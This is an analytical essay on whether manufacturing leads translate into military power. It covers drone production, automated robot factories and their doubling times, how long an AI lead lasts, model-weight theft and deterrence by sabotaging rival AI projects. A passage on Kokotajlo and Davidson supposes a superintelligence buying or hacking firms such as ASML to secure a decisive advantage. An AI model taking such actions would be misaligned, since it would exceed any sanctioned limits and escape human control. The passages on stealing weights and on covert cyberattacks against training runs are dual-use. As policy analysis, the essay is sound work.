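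Interceptors are a bigger problem, because the enemy decides how many the defender has to fire. If a country uses 1,000 in a five-week war and its factories build 500 a year, replacing them takes two years, during which a second opponent would face a weaker defence. Doubling the number of workers may not shorten that time much if a single supplier makes the rocket motors. An AI that assigns interceptors more carefully could save some of them, but each missile shot down would still take at least one.

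American purchases in 2026 suggest that much of the demand was for defence. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon statement that one office had spent about $782 million that year on equipment for the Middle East. The deliveries included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 one-way attack drones. At one drone per target, 1,300 drones would last less than four days at the average rate of American strikes. The counter-drone figure is harder to interpret because a counter-drone system can be anything from a handheld jammer to a missile launcher.

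One American weapon, the one-way attack drone LUCAS, did reach combat quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company that may have as few as 15 employees, reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. Getting a good enough design was evidently not the main obstacle. It is still unclear whether SpektreWorks or its partners could build LUCAS by the tens of thousands.

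Ferguson believes mass production would have changed the outcome of the war with Iran. In his account, the United States lost because it relied on a few expensive weapons and had let China overtake it in robots, batteries, drones and electronics. If it had built a drone industry with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea after 2022, it could have sent tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day against Iran's launchers, boats and depots, and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

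At 20,000 drones a day, 38 days of fighting would have taken 760,000 drones, most of them with far more range than an FPV drone. At $20,000 each, the bottom of the price range for Ukraine's long-range drones, they would have cost about $15 billion, or 1.5% of the roughly $1 trillion that Congress gave the American military for 2026. So money would not have been the main obstacle. But the United States would have needed nearly four times as many drones as the Drone Dominance Program will have ordered by February 2027, and much larger ones.

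Ferguson, who invests in AI companies, is less convincing about controlling large numbers of drones. He points to Chinese light shows with more than 30,000 coordinated drones, but those drones follow planned routes through open air, and nobody is jamming their signals or shooting at them. In Ukraine, one pilot still rarely controls more than eight drones at a time.

Steckler writes that faster targeting greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes but did not bring strategic success, and compares this with the hundreds of thousands of bombing sorties over Vietnam. If striking the first 13,000 targets did not change Iran's decisions, striking another 13,000 probably would not have.

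### How much of this output could become military power

Industrial output figures can make a country look militarily stronger than it is. A factory that makes camera drones does not make explosives. Ten million FPV drones a year, each carrying a kilogram of explosive, would need 10,000 tonnes of it, which only specialised plants with strict safety rules can produce. Weapons also have to survive rough transport, cold and months in storage, and they need to be more reliable than consumer drones because a soldier may die if one fails.

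Civilian industry is easier to convert to making some weapons than others. Ford had to build a new plant at Willow Run to make bombers, whereas Ukraine makes its drones from commercial parts in ordinary workshops. The difficulty of conversion is therefore a fairly weak objection to China's potential in small drones, since Chinese firms already make the motors, batteries and circuit boards that both armies in Ukraine use. It is a stronger objection for missiles, stealth aircraft and submarines, which share far fewer parts with consumer goods.

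Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to the wide use of a promising military technology. Industry is only one of them, and the others are technical problems, resistance within the armed forces, bureaucracy, politics, testing, integration into units, and the need for human approval. The study concerns autonomous drones in the American military, but most of these barriers would also slow a country that had plenty of drones.

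Testing can take longer than design. The US Navy ordered an uncrewed helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012, and it flew the next year. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval process from one or two years to as little as two weeks by letting soldiers try cheap drones at the front. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a $500 drone with a pilot, but it would be reckless for a large autonomous aircraft that might attack the wrong target.

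Training is another limit. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers there say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Even with 100 students in each class, it would produce 600 graduates a year. The Army could add courses much faster than a country could build a magnet industry, but it would need instructors who know how drones are used in war.

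More equipment does not help units that have no good use for it. For about a decade the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an older drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Crews were too busy to manage it from the cockpit, and some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because officers had little incentive to report that it was failing.

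A major war would remove some of these barriers. Steckler expects Congress to approve money quickly, the bureaucracy to speed up, and commanders to give up old habits once they see the harm those habits do. But even then, the United States would need more than a few months to create the suppliers of magnets, batteries and simple chips that it lacks. It had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and it still rushed the B-29 into service so fast that it lost more of the bombers to engine trouble than to the enemy.

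The AI boom may slow weapons production. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with data centres for engines from manufacturers such as Caterpillar, because data centres use the same engines in their generators. A country that builds more data centres to keep its lead in AI could therefore have to wait longer for its ships.

China's armed forces are also untested, having last fought a war in 1979, and Ferguson considers the country's lack of battlefield data a serious weakness in military AI. Its factories could probably supply far more drones than its forces currently know how to use. But soldiers can learn during a war, as the Ukrainians did, and a country that can replace its losses cheaply can withstand more mistakes while its soldiers learn.

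## How quickly could automated factories overturn a manufacturing lead?

Chinese firms needed decades to build the factories and suppliers behind their lead in manufacturing. If robots could build factories and more robots, a country with better AI might close such a gap much sooner. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) work out how this could happen. They use the term *industrial explosion* for the rapid, accelerating growth in production that would result. Its speed depends on the *doubling time*, the time a stock of robots, factories or other physical capital takes to double.

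The number of industrial robots in the world's factories currently doubles rather slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles in about eight years, although China's stock recently doubled in three.

### From human workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has started to improve itself rapidly, and to be slower than that self-improvement. Physical tasks are more varied than office work, and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

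In the first stage, which needs no new robots, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise them as they work. It also plans production and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double output by bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, triple it by running every firm as well as the top firms, and double it again as people who have lost desk jobs take up manual work. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

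The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms do well partly because they have good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Ten times the output also takes ten times the steel, motors and electricity, and extra workers add little where the machines already run at capacity. Still, a country that raised its output fourfold in this way would cancel a fourfold manufacturing lead without building any robots, as long as its rival did not do the same.

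In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a set of factories that together can reproduce everything in the set, though no single robot would copy itself. Some factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because most existing equipment suits human hands and bodies.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. Nobody knows how to build these tiny machines. A fourfold manufacturing lead would disappear after two doublings, probably long before anyone learned how, so the first few doublings matter most for the balance between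 two countries.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Both of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates assume today's machines and unlimited AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. The first estimate asks how long factories take to produce their own value:

doubling time = value of the physical capital ÷ value it adds in a year

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year would have a doubling time of two years, which is its capital divided by its annual value added. For American manufacturing in 2022, the paper gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, for a doubling time of 2.1 years. Both figures must be in trillions, since $2.6 billion would be about $200 a year for each American factory worker, but the ratio is the same either way. The paper's summary table inverts the fraction for this estimate and for the second one,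 but the worked examples are right.

They then lengthen the doubling time a little, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Their initial figure also ignores the cost of human labour, but they expect robots to cost less and factories to make up the difference by running day and night. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

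The calculation omits two effects that nearly cancel out. New factories can start building further factories before the two years are up, which shortens the doubling time to about 1.4 years. Machines also wear out, and at 10% a year this lengthens the doubling time to 1.8 years. More seriously, the calculation treats all output as interchangeable, but American manufacturing includes plants that make breakfast cereal or medicines and cannot make machine tools such as lathes.

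The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs around the clock works three times as many hours, and if it is also twice as productive as the average worker, its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and gets a yearly return of 200%, with a payback time of just under six months.

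Davidson and Hadshar explain that a doubling time of five months is too short because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers normally spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every two years, manufacturers have to recover the cost in two years, so the factory cost per robot is five times as high. Even if the whole $100,000 price were factory cost, it would rise to $500,000, close to the $480,000 a robot would earn in two years. A doubling time of one to two years therefore seems affordable. Davidson and Hadshar then allow up to another halving of the doubling time because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price, and again arrive at about a year or less.

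The main text gives the first doubling time as "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong, which supports the longer figure.

### The head start a smaller country needs

Suppose a country's industrial capital doubles every T years, while its rival has r times as much capital and stands still. After t years the first country's capital has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). It draws level when that factor equals r:

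t = T × log₂ r

Here log₂ r is the number of doublings it takes to grow r-fold. A fourfold gap takes two doublings, so with a doubling time of one year, the smaller country needs a head start of two years.

| Doubling time | Rival twice as large | Rival four times as large | Rival nine times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 3.2 years |
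| 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 8 years (industrial robots in 2025) | 8 years | 16 years | 25 years |

China's manufacturing output is a little more than twice that of the United States, and it installed nine times as many robots in 2025. A six-month head start is enough to catch up with a rival four times as large only if capital doubles every three months, which is four times as fast as Davidson and Hadshar estimate.

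A real rival would keep growing. If its capital doubles every S years, the time to draw level becomes:

t = log₂ r ÷ (1/T − 1/S)

A country with a quarter of its rival's manufacturing output would catch up in three years if its output doubled every year and the rival's doubled every three years. It would take two years if the rival's output did not grow. If the rival learned to automate after only one year and then grew just as fast, the gap would shrink from fourfold to about 2.5-fold and stay there, so the smaller country would never catch up.

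The smaller country also has to choose between growth and weapons. The formula assumes that all robots and factories are used to build more robots and factories. If half of the output goes into drones, growth is half as fast and the two-year head start becomes four years. A country that puts everything into growth has few new weapons until it shifts production to them, and a rival that can see the factories being built has a reason to attack before then.

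### When growth speeds up

The discussion so far assumes a constant doubling time, but it could shrink as manufacturers gain experience. In studies collected by Davidson and Hadshar, production has to double about three times before costs halve across the economy as a whole. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take six years.

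Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive. Their most aggressive extrapolation to that number gives a doubling time of less than a second. Physical limits would prevent growth that fast, so the result mainly shows that such curves are unreliable far outside the data.

In its essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Forethought applies the same idea to whole economies. In recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, which is what *superexponential* means here:

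Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two economies have outputs of 100 and 80, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. They start out growing at 10% and 8% a year. After nine years the larger has reached 1,000 and the smaller 286, so the lead has grown from 25% to 250%. Less than a year later, the larger economy produces 26 times as much as the smaller.

By this argument, the country with more industry at the start has the advantage. If the United States and China automated at the same time, China's larger industry would pull further ahead. A smaller country would have to overtake the larger one before it could benefit from the acceleration.

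Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three quarters trade freely among themselves, they grow faster than the United States, as one larger economy. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

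Such a bloc would still have to cut off its rivals, and no country makes everything it needs. In Forethought's example, an abrupt end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A gradual separation would reduce output less. The essay tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to keep others from copying its technology. It predicts that, by default, most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, where most of the world's workers and factories are.

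### RAND's model of a lasting lead

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, models two blocs to find out when an early lead in AGI fades and when it feeds on itself. In the simplest case, the leader has better AI (a technology gap) and uses more of it (a deployment gap):

growth of the technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

growth of the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + μ × deployment gap

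If the follower catches up by copying, λ and μ are negative and each gap shrinks on its own. But using AI widely also yields experience that improves it (β), and better AI gets used more (ρ), so the lead still grows if βρ is greater than λμ. With λ and μ both at −0.2, the lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (0.01 < 0.04) and grows if both are 0.9 (0.81 > 0.04). It also grows if λ is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up AI development.

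The full model adds a limit on computing hardware. A shortage of chips and data centres slows the leader at first, but a richer leader can afford to build more of them, and the shortage then holds back the follower.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead kept growing but stayed modest, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. The runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, and 96% of them had a positive λ. Extending the initial head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly, but barely changed how often the lead faded.

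These percentages depend on the range assumed for λ and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight runs began with AI that speeds up its own development. Someone who doubts this will happen would choose a lower range and get far fewer lasting leads. The model is more useful for comparing causes. Once the leader was five times as rich, strong restrictions on its chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of runs with it.

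The model is less informative about factories. It has only one kind of good, so the leading country cannot run short of magnets while having plenty of software, and "hardware" means the equipment that runs AI. An income gap that takes ten years to open also comes too late to help in a war that starts in the second year.

### What could slow the doublings

A robot factory produces nothing until it is finished. Suppose a finished factory produces a times its cost in value each year, and a new one takes c years to build. If all output goes into new factories, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gc), and the doubling time is about 0.69/g years.

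| Yearly output relative to the factory's cost | Instant construction | 1 year to build | 3 years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (about today's American average) | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 0.35 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

Faster construction matters as much as better robots. When factories take three years to build, making them four times as productive only halves the time capital takes to double. For capital to double every three months with a construction time of six months, a factory would have to produce 11 times its own cost every year. Davidson and Hadshar say a new factory usually takes one to two years to build and note that Tesla's Shanghai plant took less than one. RAND cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants.

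A single sector can grow faster than this by drawing workers, metal and whole companies from the rest of the economy, as American aircraft production did in the Second World War. A country that wants more drones likewise needs to double only the part of its industry that makes them. But China has a larger industry to draw on, so it can match this kind of growth more easily than slower kinds.

Energy is unlikely to stop the first two doublings. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, ten million robots would need one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Smelting the metal for the robots and their factories would take far more power, so a country would still have to build power stations at nearly the same pace as factories.

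Davidson and Hadshar guess that minerals will not be a lasting limit either, because shortages have never capped economic growth for long. This argument is strong over decades, since people find substitutes and open new mines, but much weaker over two years, because robots need the same kind of magnets as drones. If each humanoid took three kilograms of magnets, a million would need 3,000 tonnes, 50% more than Europe's expected output in 2025. China could also refuse to supply a country that was trying to overtake it.

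Machine tools may be harder to replace. These are the lathes, mills and grinding machines that cut metal parts for other machines, including new machine tools. If the number of robots doubles every year but the number of precision grinders doubles every four years, factories will soon have more robots than they can use. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of equipment that improves slowly could hold back the rest.

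Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason is that they usually assume technology makes human workers more productive rather than replacing them completely. RAND describes its own assumption of complete replacement as uncommon. This assumption greatly affects predicted growth. In the economic model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output grows without limit in a finite time once capital accumulates and machines take over every task. But if people still have to do 5% of the work and the number of workers cannot increase, output can grow at most twentyfold.

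A twentyfold increase is more than four doublings, and overturning a fourfold lead takes two. A manufacturing lead could therefore disappear even if economists are right that growth will not explode. It would survive only if the obstacles to growth appeared during the first doubling or two.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots were still far from building other robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence from February, found autonomous robots working in warehouses, where they picked up thousands of kinds of objects with over 99% reliability. Assembly, which matters most for making machines, was still mostly limited to the laboratory. In the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people.

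A robot also has to cope with tasks that nobody has trained it for. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) describes how the American company Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out from 176 examples, about eight hours of data. Across a set of such household tasks, its robots succeeded 52% of the time. Progress has been quick since then. In August 2026 two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, announced models that can learn a new task from a single demonstration. Skild's can learn tasks of up to ten minutes. But building an engine takes hours, and robots still lose track of what they have already done.

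Factories have begun to use humanoid robots for single steps. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for BMW over 11 months. In China, a robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The sewing-technology company Aitu told Xinhua that its garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months but could not run a whole production process without people. In Qianjiang Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), Aitu's chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a human worker's.

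Those numbers allow a rough check on the five-month payback. A robot that works at 25% of human speed but for three times the hours does three quarters of one person's work, worth $30,000 a year at American wages instead of $240,000. Humanoids have become cheaper, with an average price of about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, so a robot could still earn back its purchase price in about a year. But Understanding AI notes that a robot's price has usually been well under half the cost of putting it to work, which pushes the payback beyond two years. Earning back that cost by laying out fabric also doesn't produce another robot, so payback time is a fair guide to doubling time only when robots can do all the jobs involved in making robots.

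Estimates of how many humanoid robots do real work vary widely. The research firm IDC, cited by Sellers, estimates that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 30% of them went into real-world work. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of 19,100, with over 70% for industrial and commercial use. By either estimate, at most about 14,000 new humanoids went to work, compared with the world's 5 million industrial robots.

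Many of the others went to training centres like the one Reuters describes in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), where people in headsets steer humanoids through simple tasks to produce training data. A beginner may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement.

The consulting firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that new methods rarely go from a lab demonstration to a working robot in under ten years. Both forecasts assume people do most of the engineering. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* explains that better AI has not changed this yet because robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data, so a new frontier model does not directly produce a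 better robot. That could change if frontier models learned to control robots themselves or found much better ways to train them. Anthropic found that today's frontier models cannot control a humanoid without a separately trained movement model. On a good run, though, a general-purpose model with no robotics training can put a plate on a stove.

Companies are already building robot factories. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory* describes a Chinese plant that finishes a humanoid every ten minutes and should make 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or one shift a day for most of a year. The plant could make several times as many if it ran around the clock and had enough parts. In the last quarter of 2026, Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line in California. It expects to take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about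 a million a year.

Chinese manufacturers built at least 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If their robots are the first that can build other robots, automation will extend China's manufacturing lead instead of overturning it.

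## How long would a lead in design or production last?

A lead in production should outlast a lead in design. A government that obtains the right files can copy a rival's weapon design within hours, but it needs years to build the factories and supply chains to match the rival's output. However, factories are large, fixed and easy to find, and a rival that sees them being built may attack instead of competing.

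### How far ahead the AI leaders are

Some companies publish their AI models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable model trails the best model on public sale by six to seven months in hacking ability.

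According to 华侨网's *美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that the American lead over China in AI is a matter of months. Such estimates leave out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real lead is longer than estimated.

A lead of a few months in AI leaves little time to turn a better model into a weapon. Suppose one country leads by three months, and both it and its rival need two years to get from an idea to full production. The leader then has the new weapon three months before its rival. If the rival's factories can get into production four months sooner, the rival has it first.

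### Stealing a model and stealing a weapon

A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Copying it at a hundredth of that speed would take about nine days but might attract less attention. Companies can make theft harder by limiting how much data can leave their servers.

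A rival may be able to copy an advance without stealing anything. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. The announcement included a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time, and that alone made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers.

Stealing even a perfect copy of an AI model closes the gap only for a while, because the original developer keeps improving its own version. The thief also needs chips. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that country can put ten times as many AI engineers to work.

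Weapons are harder to copy than AI models because the copier still has to manufacture them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that copying has become harder since then because weapons are far more complex and much of the knowledge needed to make them is the unwritten experience of engineers. The first American stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983. China's J-20 stealth fighter followed in 2017, despite years of Chinese hacking of American defence companies, and its engines were a persistent problem.

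Simple weapons such as FPV drones and Iran's Shahed spread much faster, because the enemy can collect examples from the battlefield and buy the same commercial parts.

AI could shorten the lead in complex weapons too. An AI that understood jet engines as well as the best engineers could supply much of the knowledge missing from stolen drawings. A country with good factories and the second-best AI might benefit most.

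### Horowitz on cost and organisational change

Michael Horowitz offers a more general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich countries, while a need for deep reorganisation favours forces that are willing to experiment and have few old habits to protect, often newcomers. The first three rows of the table are cases Horowitz examines, and the last applies the theory to small drones.

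| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation needed | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Little | Five major powers had them within 19 years |
| Aircraft carriers | High | A great deal | Only a few navies have ever operated large carrier fleets |
| Suicide bombing | Low | A great deal | Newer militant groups adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and other older ones did not |
| FPV drones | Low | Little for a few teams, much more for a whole army | Within months between Russia and Ukraine, much more slowly elsewhere |

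An innovator's lead should last longest when the innovation is expensive and requires extensive reorganisation, but only if the innovator manages to reorganise. Britain had the first aircraft carriers, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using theirs better. A country that invents superb autonomous weapons could lose its lead the same way if its officers add them to their existing force without reorganising it.

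Horowitz's theory also implies that the capacity to manufacture weapons gives a state only a limited advantage by itself. Autonomous drones may be cheap, but using a million of them means changing training, supply and command, and probably the careers of people who fly crewed aircraft. China could build the drones long before its armed forces had made those changes, and so could the United States if AI solved its production problem.

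### Davidson and Kokotajlo on copying

These historical rates may not hold once AI speeds up research. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, expects new technology to spread quickly anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the leader could move too fast for anyone to copy.

Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to help factories abroad build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation abroad too. To stop this, the US government would have to ban some very profitable sales, and the customers might switch to Chinese AI. Forethought thinks such a ban is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power could also impose one.

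In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in that era could have conquered the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in the faster one. Leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because they depend on people and institutions that would change much less. A lead of three months would fall just below that range of 0.3 to 3 years.

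Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) withdraws part of his argument. Suppose a company has 100 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, so the company is a year ahead. If public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need 1,000 secret discoveries, which it could make only by doing a large share of all research itself. Kokotajlo still thinks that starting with 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough.

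In a reply to Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo considered a case where only one country has superintelligence. If that country advances at 100 times the normal speed, and German engineers need six months to take apart and copy one of its machines, it makes 50 years of progress while they work. Spies would also find less to steal, since AI systems would do the work and hardly any human would know the secrets.

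Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because the copier has a finished product to study. That is a good point if the copier has similar AI, but Kokotajlo was assuming it did not. Davidson then accepted that during very rapid AI progress, a country whose AI was six months behind might be unable to catch up.

They still disagree about factories. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals had comparable AI. The United States has about 15% of world manufacturing, so by the head-start formula it would have to double its industry 2.5 times to match everyone else. With a six-month lead, that means doubling every 2.4 months, assuming other countries' industry didn't grow. Kokotajlo thinks even Israel could outgrow the world with such a lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Israel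 produces roughly 0.5% of world output, so its industry would have to double about every three and a half weeks.

Davidson doubts that doubling times would fall below three months so soon after the jump in AI. The leader would also need help from firms with knowledge it lacks, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligence could buy or hack such a firm, or hire away its suppliers. Davidson thinks that would still take many months, partly because ASML keeps important data on machines with no internet connection.

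Kokotajlo is right only if one country keeps superintelligence to itself for several months and its factories double every few weeks or months during that time. Davidson is right if rivals get similar AI while the factories are still growing, or if competing companies sell the best AI abroad. Conditions in late 2026 are much closer to Davidson's, since several companies compete to sell the best AI and the world's stock of industrial robots takes about eight years to double. A sudden jump in AI research would make such a monopoly more likely, but doubling factories that quickly would also require machines that nobody has built yet.

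### Deterrence by sabotage

Kokotajlo's scenario also assumes that other countries let the leader finish. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they would intervene. It proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation deters both sides from starting a nuclear war. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might first use a covert cyberattack to spoil a model's training, then bomb the data centre if that failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think China and the United States are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt.

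Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. Mazarr has since set out the objections and an alternative in a separate essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

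Sabotage might work without hitting every target if the attacker only needs to delay a project. Suppose a project has six months of work left and its speed is proportional to its computing power. Destroying half of its chips would make the remaining work take a year, which might let a rival three months behind take the lead. But the victim could retaliate against the rival's data centres, and then both would be slower.

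Knowing when to act is harder. Preparations for a nuclear test are fairly distinctive, but training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without cause. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer breakthroughs but attack more harmless projects.

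Mazarr also thinks the threat could encourage a race, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, in what the RAND critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first, whereas the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by doing so.

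Covert sabotage of AI projects is likely whether or not a government announces it as policy. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The attack delayed the programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Sabotage may well delay AI projects without deterring them either.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also disperse and protect its computing equipment, improve its intelligence gathering and keep up in AI. Frelinger and Mueller similarly recommend preparing to withstand an opponent's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Both approaches depend on a lead growing slowly enough for the other side to adapt. Mazarr expects this because he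 thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and take years to turn into usable products.

### Striking before the build-up is complete

A country that expects to lose its position has a reason to fight while it still can. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. According to the post, a race to superintelligence creates the same temptation, because the country about to finish first has a reason to use its advantage immediately and the one about to finish second has a reason to prevent that. The United States did not attack in the 1940s, so the temptation does not always lead to an attack.

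The incentive to attack a rival's project depends on how likely the danger is and how well an attack would work. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival's project will lead to its own subjugation, and a 50% chance that an attack would stop the project. Attacking lowers the chance of subjugation by 35 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm from the war is less than 35% of the harm from being subjugated. A war between nuclear powers could do about as much harm as subjugation, or more.

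Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that influence the decision to launch such an attack. Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more willing to act early, but could also discourage them from taking a great risk to avert a danger of unclear size and timing. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from this research that telling governments how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely, although keeping them ignorant seems crazy.

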